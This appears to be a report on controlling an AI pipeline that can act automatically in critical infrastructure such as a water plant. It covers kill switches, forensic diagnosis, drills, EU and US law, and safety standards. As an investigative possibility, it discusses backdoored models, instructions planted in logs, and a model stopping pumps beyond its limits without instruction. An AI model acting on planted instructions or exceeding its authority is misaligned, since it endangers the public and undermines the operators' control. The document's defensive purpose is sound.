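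The switch that withdraws the AI pipeline's authority should block its commands at the gateway but leave its monitoring on, so the operator still gets alerts. The switch must not depend on the AI's cooperation or on any account the AI can use. Disabling the pipeline's account may not be enough. The FBI warns that blocking new logins may leave existing sessions open, so a pipeline that is already logged in could keep sending commands. Staff must test that the switch ends those sessions and cancels the access tokens.

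Switching off the AI also leaves its earlier actions in place. A pump may still be stopped or a workstation isolated, so the operator needs a list of every action still in effect, showing when each will end and how to reverse it. If the supplier runs the AI, the contract has to let the operator switch it off, as CISA and its partners advise for AI features in OT products.

### Finding the cause of a wrong action

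Suppose the pipeline stops the inlet pump at 2:10 a.m. with a score of 0.34, just above its threshold of 0.30, and the operator finds no emergency. Staff should first return that response to approval mode and restore the water supply. They should then save the evidence before anybody resets a machine, because a reboot erases its memory. In its alert, CISA advises practising how to collect disk images, files and memory captures so that staff can do it quickly.

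Before examining the AI, the engineer should compare the command in the pipeline's log with the one the PLC received. If they differ, somebody or something changed the command on the way, and the model's original command may have been correct.

If they match, the engineer checks whether the recorded inputs were correct, using measurements that do not pass through the suspect equipment. The pipeline's log might show a tank level of 4.6 m when a pressure gauge with its own cable showed 3.1 m. A mark on the tank wall, the pump's electricity use and the volume delivered to the town can help the engineer determine which is right.

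The engineer then replays the recorded inputs through a known-good copy of the model on an isolated computer. This copy must date from the acceptance tests and have a matching fingerprint, because a backup from last week might contain the same tampering. The replay should start from the saved internal state, or from far enough back for the inputs to rebuild that state.

| Do the inputs match independent measurements? | Does the good copy give the same score? | Most likely cause |
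|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A spoofed or faulty sensor |
| Yes | No | A compromised model, or an update that changed it by mistake |
| Yes | Yes | A bad threshold, or a flaw that both copies share |
| No | No | More than one fault, which the plant should treat as an attack until it knows better |

In the example, the copy also gives 0.34, which points to the sensor. The engineer can confirm this by replacing 4.6 m with 3.1 m and running the copy again. If the score drops to 0.02, the false reading caused the stop. The engineer must then examine the sensor, its wiring and the PLC to find out whether an attacker or a broken part produced the reading.

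If the level really was 4.6 m and the copy scores only 0.05, the live model has changed. The engineer should be able to find out when by comparing fingerprints, settings and update records, and can then check whether the supplier released that version.

The third row takes the most work. The engineer tests the threshold by checking the calibration against the parallel run. If only one of 40 windows with similar scores was a real threat, a score of 0.34 should not have stopped the pump. The estimated harm from stopping the pump may also have been too low.

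A backdoor already in the model during acceptance testing would produce the same result, because the good copy contains it too. Text planted in a log would also produce it. To test for planted text, the engineer can replace all text from outsiders with neutral labels and replay the case. If the model no longer makes the proposal, the text probably caused it. If the engineer suspects a trigger in network traffic, changing one feature at a time may reveal an odd setting that moves the score far more than it should. The engineer can also compare the results with those of a differently trained model.

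Investigators need to replay the same input several times because a language model can answer it differently each time. If the live model proposes a reset in 18 of 20 replays and the good copy in two, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both propose it about once in 20, the plant may have encountered a rare error. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor. Investigators who find no false sensor reading, planted text or altered file should therefore consider whether the model exceeded its limits without instruction.

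### Recovery and drills

The reason for withdrawing authority determines how far back in the test sequence the pipeline has to go. A bad threshold may need only a replay of old data and a new period of parallel running. If a sensor was spoofed, the plant has to secure it and repeat the false-sensor tests before restoring any action that depends on that sensor. If the model was compromised, the pipeline should go back to emulation, even if the supplier has sent a replacement, because the tests of the old model don't cover the new one.

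Before reconnecting anything, staff should reload PLC programs from trusted copies, change any passwords and keys the intruder could have read, and check the instruments by hand. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly call for verifying and strengthening containment before an AI agent resumes work. The plant should add the incident to its injected tests and warn other sites that run the same model.

Some of this depends on the supplier, who may hold the model's files and training records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on incidents involving advanced AI, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. A plant can't wait for that guidance, so it should agree with its supplier in advance on who keeps which records and how quickly they will be available.

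Drills show whether the people and equipment can do all this in time. In one drill, a single night operator has to notice that a pump has been wrongly stopped, switch off the pipeline's authority and restart the pump. If the level in the 50 m² tank starts at 3 m, must stay above 1 m and falls 3 cm a minute, the operator has about 67 minutes. Suppose noticing the stop takes 12 minutes, switching off the authority takes five, and reaching the pump and restarting it by hand takes 40. The total is 57 minutes, which leaves about 10 minutes to spare. If the level started at 2.5 m, the operator would have only 50 minutes, so the plant would need a quicker restart or a rule against automatic stops at that level. The crew should run the drill on a replica or while the other tank maintains the supply.

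Another drill can test how well the team diagnoses faults. A supervisor secretly introduces a false sensor reading, an altered model or a bad threshold on the test bed, and the team has to identify which it is from the logs. If they can't, the supervisor should find out whether they lacked the skill or the logs lacked the necessary data. The plant should repeat both drills after staff changes and major updates, at least once without access to the supplier's support line.

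## What law and safety standards require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that bans automatic threat responses in critical infrastructure or requires a person to approve each one. Legal duties depend on what the response can do, who operates the infrastructure and where it is. Most of the EU's detailed AI rules for these systems start in December 2027, but cybersecurity law already covers many operators.

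### When the EU treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689; European Union, 2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals and oil pipelines are not on this list. Article 6(1) also classifies AI safety components of regulated products, such as rail systems and radio equipment, as high-risk.

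The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes". An intrusion detector that only sends alerts fits this description, but a system that blocks an intruder by stopping a pump is much harder to classify.

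A supplier could reasonably argue that such a system is not high-risk, because it targets intruders and the Omnibus leaves the provider to determine the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, a term that, read literally, includes attackers. Under the guidelines, a backup that could prevent the harm, such as a float switch, is also relevant to the classification.

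The case against is stronger, partly because a recital cannot override the articles of a regulation. The system stops the pump to prevent an overflow, so its purpose is no longer purely digital. The Commission's list of safety functions includes triggering a "safe stop" when a dangerous condition occurs. A needless stop could also leave fire crews without water, so the second half of the definition is also relevant.

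This table applies the rules to the water plant. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court has ruled on a case like this.

| What the pipeline may do | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert security staff to an intruder | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Block an unknown office laptop | Probably not | It has little physical effect |
| Isolate the only HMI | Unclear | The purpose is cybersecurity, but a mistake leaves nobody able to watch the tanks |
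| Stop the inlet pump because of an intruder | Probably | It acts on the process to prevent physical harm |
| Stop the inlet pump because the level is too high | Yes | It performs a safe stop |

The Commission's draft would apply these requirements only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical entities under a separate directive on resilience. A small waterworks may not be identified as one. Operators can keep their status confidential, so a supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, but those operators can still demand a compliant product in the contract.

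A system may still be high-risk even if a human must approve its actions. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid shutdowns, but not when a grid operator checks its output before acting. It is unclear which example a proposal to stop pump 1 would match. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but under the draft guidelines a system that makes a specific recommendation does not qualify.

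The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also predate the Omnibus. The separate draft for regulated products puts more weight on what happens when a component fails. Under that draft, even a system meant only for efficiency may qualify as high-risk if its malfunction could create a hazard, according to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) says that draft may also cover cybersecurity AI. An operator that wants to let AI stop pumps should therefore plan for the high-risk rules.

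### What the high-risk rules require

The Act divides legal duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

| | Before switching on | While the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage the risks, document the system, build in logging and oversight, assess conformity and register it | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents |
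| Deployer | Assign trained people with authority to intervene, and inform the workers affected | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it becomes dangerous |

For critical infrastructure on the Annex III list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an operator that wants an independent check has to arrange one.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A stop switch that left the inlet pump as the AI had last set it might not meet the safe-state requirement. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action.

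The Act requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy, but it does not settle whether a plant with nobody on site at night can comply. An on-call engineer might be enough when the system blocks a laptop for ten minutes, but that would be hard to defend if it stopped a pump and the tank could drain before the engineer logged in.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum figure, and a water plant could not work out from a declared 99% how many false alarms to expect. Robustness can include backups and fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning needs protection against feedback loops, in which its own biased output becomes training data. The cybersecurity measures must address poisoned data, poisoned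 models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, where relevant. A product that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is treated as meeting the matching parts of Article 15.

### When the EU rules apply

The Omnibus moved the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules for the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The EU also moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into the Machinery Regulation, which is to gain equivalent AI requirements by that same date.

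One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development, so nobody can yet buy a detector certified against a harmonised standard for robustness or human oversight.

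Systems already in use before the deadline get a grace period. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a model in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. An operator could save money by buying early, but it would be running a system that nobody had to assess under the Act.

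### NIS2 and automatic response

The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists, including energy, drinking water, transport and health, and it covers critical entities of any size. Each member state puts it into national law, so the details vary.

NIS2 has no specific rule on automatic response, and one of its recitals encourages using AI to detect and prevent attacks. But Article 21 requires operators to manage risks to their networks in proportion to the danger, and its list of measures includes incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security, access control and checks on whether the measures work. Software that can stop a pump affects all five. Under Article 20, management must approve these measures, oversee them and take training, and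 can be liable for failures. The decision to let software stop pumps should therefore go to the board as well as the security team.

Article 23 requires the operator to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that notification. An incident is an event that compromises data or the availability of services provided through network and information systems. On a natural reading, this includes a needless automatic shutdown that cuts off a town's water, even if no attacker is involved. The early warning must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act, so staff have a day to form a first view of the cause.

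The AI Act will require providers to file a separate report with the market surveillance authority. They will have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, though a pump that restarts after an hour may not qualify. The Act narrows this duty for some providers that already report under equivalent EU laws.

### What is binding in the United States

The power sector has the clearest binding rules. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which FERC approves, apply to the bulk power system (roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations) but not to most local distribution.

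The standards classify equipment by how it could affect the grid and have no separate category for AI. Under NERC's glossary, a device is a bulk electric system (BES) cyber asset if its misuse or failure could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI server that can open a transmission breaker would probably meet that definition, while one that can only send alerts would more likely count as a monitoring system, which has its own requirements.

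Before switching on such a server, the operator must follow CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes. For the systems it covers, staff must authorise changes to the recorded software and check that existing security controls still work. At the most important sites, they must also test changes before making them. The standard does not mention model weights, so a supplier might argue that retraining isn't a software change, but an operator would be wise to treat it as one.

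A newer standard, CIP-015, requires monitoring inside the protected networks of important sites, with deadlines starting in 2028. Operators must detect unusual traffic and evaluate it to decide what to do, but they don't have to block it automatically.

If an attack disrupts grid operations, CIP-008 requires the operator to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA within one hour of determining that the incident is reportable. The deadline is longer for attempted attacks on covered systems. An AI error with no suspected attack would not normally be reportable under CIP-008. Another standard, EOP-004, could still require a report if the error cut off at least 200 or 300 MW of firm demand, depending on the company's size, for at least 15 minutes.

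The Safe Drinking Water Act requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their facilities, including automated systems, and to keep an emergency response plan. The act doesn't set technical limits on automatic action.

Congress passed a wider reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022. It requires covered operators to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Operators need to confirm the rule's status before building these deadlines into a response plan.

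NIST's AI work is voluntary, as is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. One example in their April concept note is AI agents for autonomous incident response, with tested guardrails. The note also lists deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation as needs the profile will address. It invites contributions but contains no requirements that an operator could test a product against. NIST has also published a preliminary draft of a profile on cybersecurity and AI.

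### Why learned models fit safety standards badly

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Neither is itself a law, but regulators, insurers and parties to contracts often rely on them. They matter whenever a plant depends on equipment to reduce a physical risk.

Both standards use safety integrity levels (SIL). Equipment that acts only occasionally meets SIL 1 if it fails on fewer than one demand in 10, SIL 2 if it fails on fewer than one in 100, and SIL 3 if it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Suppose tank 1 would overflow once a year without protection, and the company can accept one overflow in 200 years. The protection may then fail on at most one demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2.

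Even for a detector that caught 99.7% of overflows in the supplier's tests, the standards require evidence that engineers have controlled systematic faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do. For ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result. But they don't write a requirement for each weight in a neural network, and a test can run every line of the program that multiplies those weights without showing what the model will do with an unfamiliar reading.

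Each retrained version of a model is a modification, so engineers have to analyse its effects and repeat the relevant checks. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though it was written before modern neural networks.

Statistical testing alone can't easily show that an automatic response is reliable enough. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in 200 with 95% confidence takes about 600 realistic demands without a failure. At one real demand a year, that would take about 600 years, and staged demands count only if they resemble real ones.

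IEC 61511 offers a more practical solution. It lets a plant credit an ordinary control system, one not built to the safety standard, with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. If the plant gave the AI full credit, independent equipment would still have to provide a factor of 20 to reach the required 200. It is simpler and safer to give the AI no credit and rely on the float switch and its pump cut-out for the full reduction.

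ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies the AI's role separately from its technology. At usage level A1, the AI makes automatic decisions within a safety function, such as tripping a pump. At A2, it supports the safety function without making decisions, for instance by diagnosing a worn switch. Level B covers AI used only as a development tool. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated enough to have no effect.

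An AI that controls the inlet while a separate float switch protects against overflow would be at level C. The AI can still weaken that protection by causing the switch to be needed more often. If bad commands cause the liquid to rise dangerously high five times a year instead of once, a switch that fails once in every 200 times it is needed will allow an overflow every 40 years on average, instead of every 200.

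The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A learned intrusion detector would probably belong in Class II or III. One remedy in the report is to supervise the AI with conventional software, an approach similar to the Simplex architecture.

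The report is only informative, so no one can certify a detector against it. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's ideas into something an assessor can check. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

### Who answers for a wrong action

Regulators usually still hold the operator responsible. A power company cannot pass its CIP duties to a supplier by contract, and NIS2 requires the operator to manage supplier risk.

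The AI Act can also turn an operator into a provider. Suppose the water company buys a detector sold only for cybersecurity alerts and connects its output to the inlet pump. Under Article 25, if this change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk, the company becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. An integrator that makes the connection, or sells the combined system under its own name, could also become a provider.

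The original supplier must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. Some free and open-source components are exempt. The Omnibus added fines for breaching these duties. The company should therefore read the detector's terms of use before connecting it to other systems.

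The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets rules on compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, including a defect in an update under its control. It also can't reduce what it owes an injured person merely because an attacker exploited the defect.

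The directive compensates people, not companies, for injury and certain other losses. A resident whose home floods after a faulty update might have a claim against the supplier. The water company would have to rely on its contract or national law to recover the cost of its damaged pump or lost revenue. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so the rules for negligence claims still differ between countries.

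In the United States, state law and contracts decide most such claims. Courts have differed on whether software counts as a product, and suppliers' contracts often cap what they will pay. The likely answers for a needless pump stop depend on its cause:

| Cause | Who probably answers | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The operator set the threshold below the recommended value | Operator | Whether the supplier should have prevented that setting |
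| An integrator connected an alert-only detector to the pump | Integrator, and the operator if it approved the connection | How clearly the supplier had to warn against it |
| The supplier released a faulty model update | Supplier | Whether the operator should have tested the update first |
| An intruder planted text in a log | The intruder, if anyone can find him | How much resistance to planted text a buyer can expect, and whether the operator gave the model too much authority |

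Liability is unsettled when a language model follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its input, because no known model resists every such instruction. A court would have to decide whether the model was defective or the operator was careless to let it control a pump.
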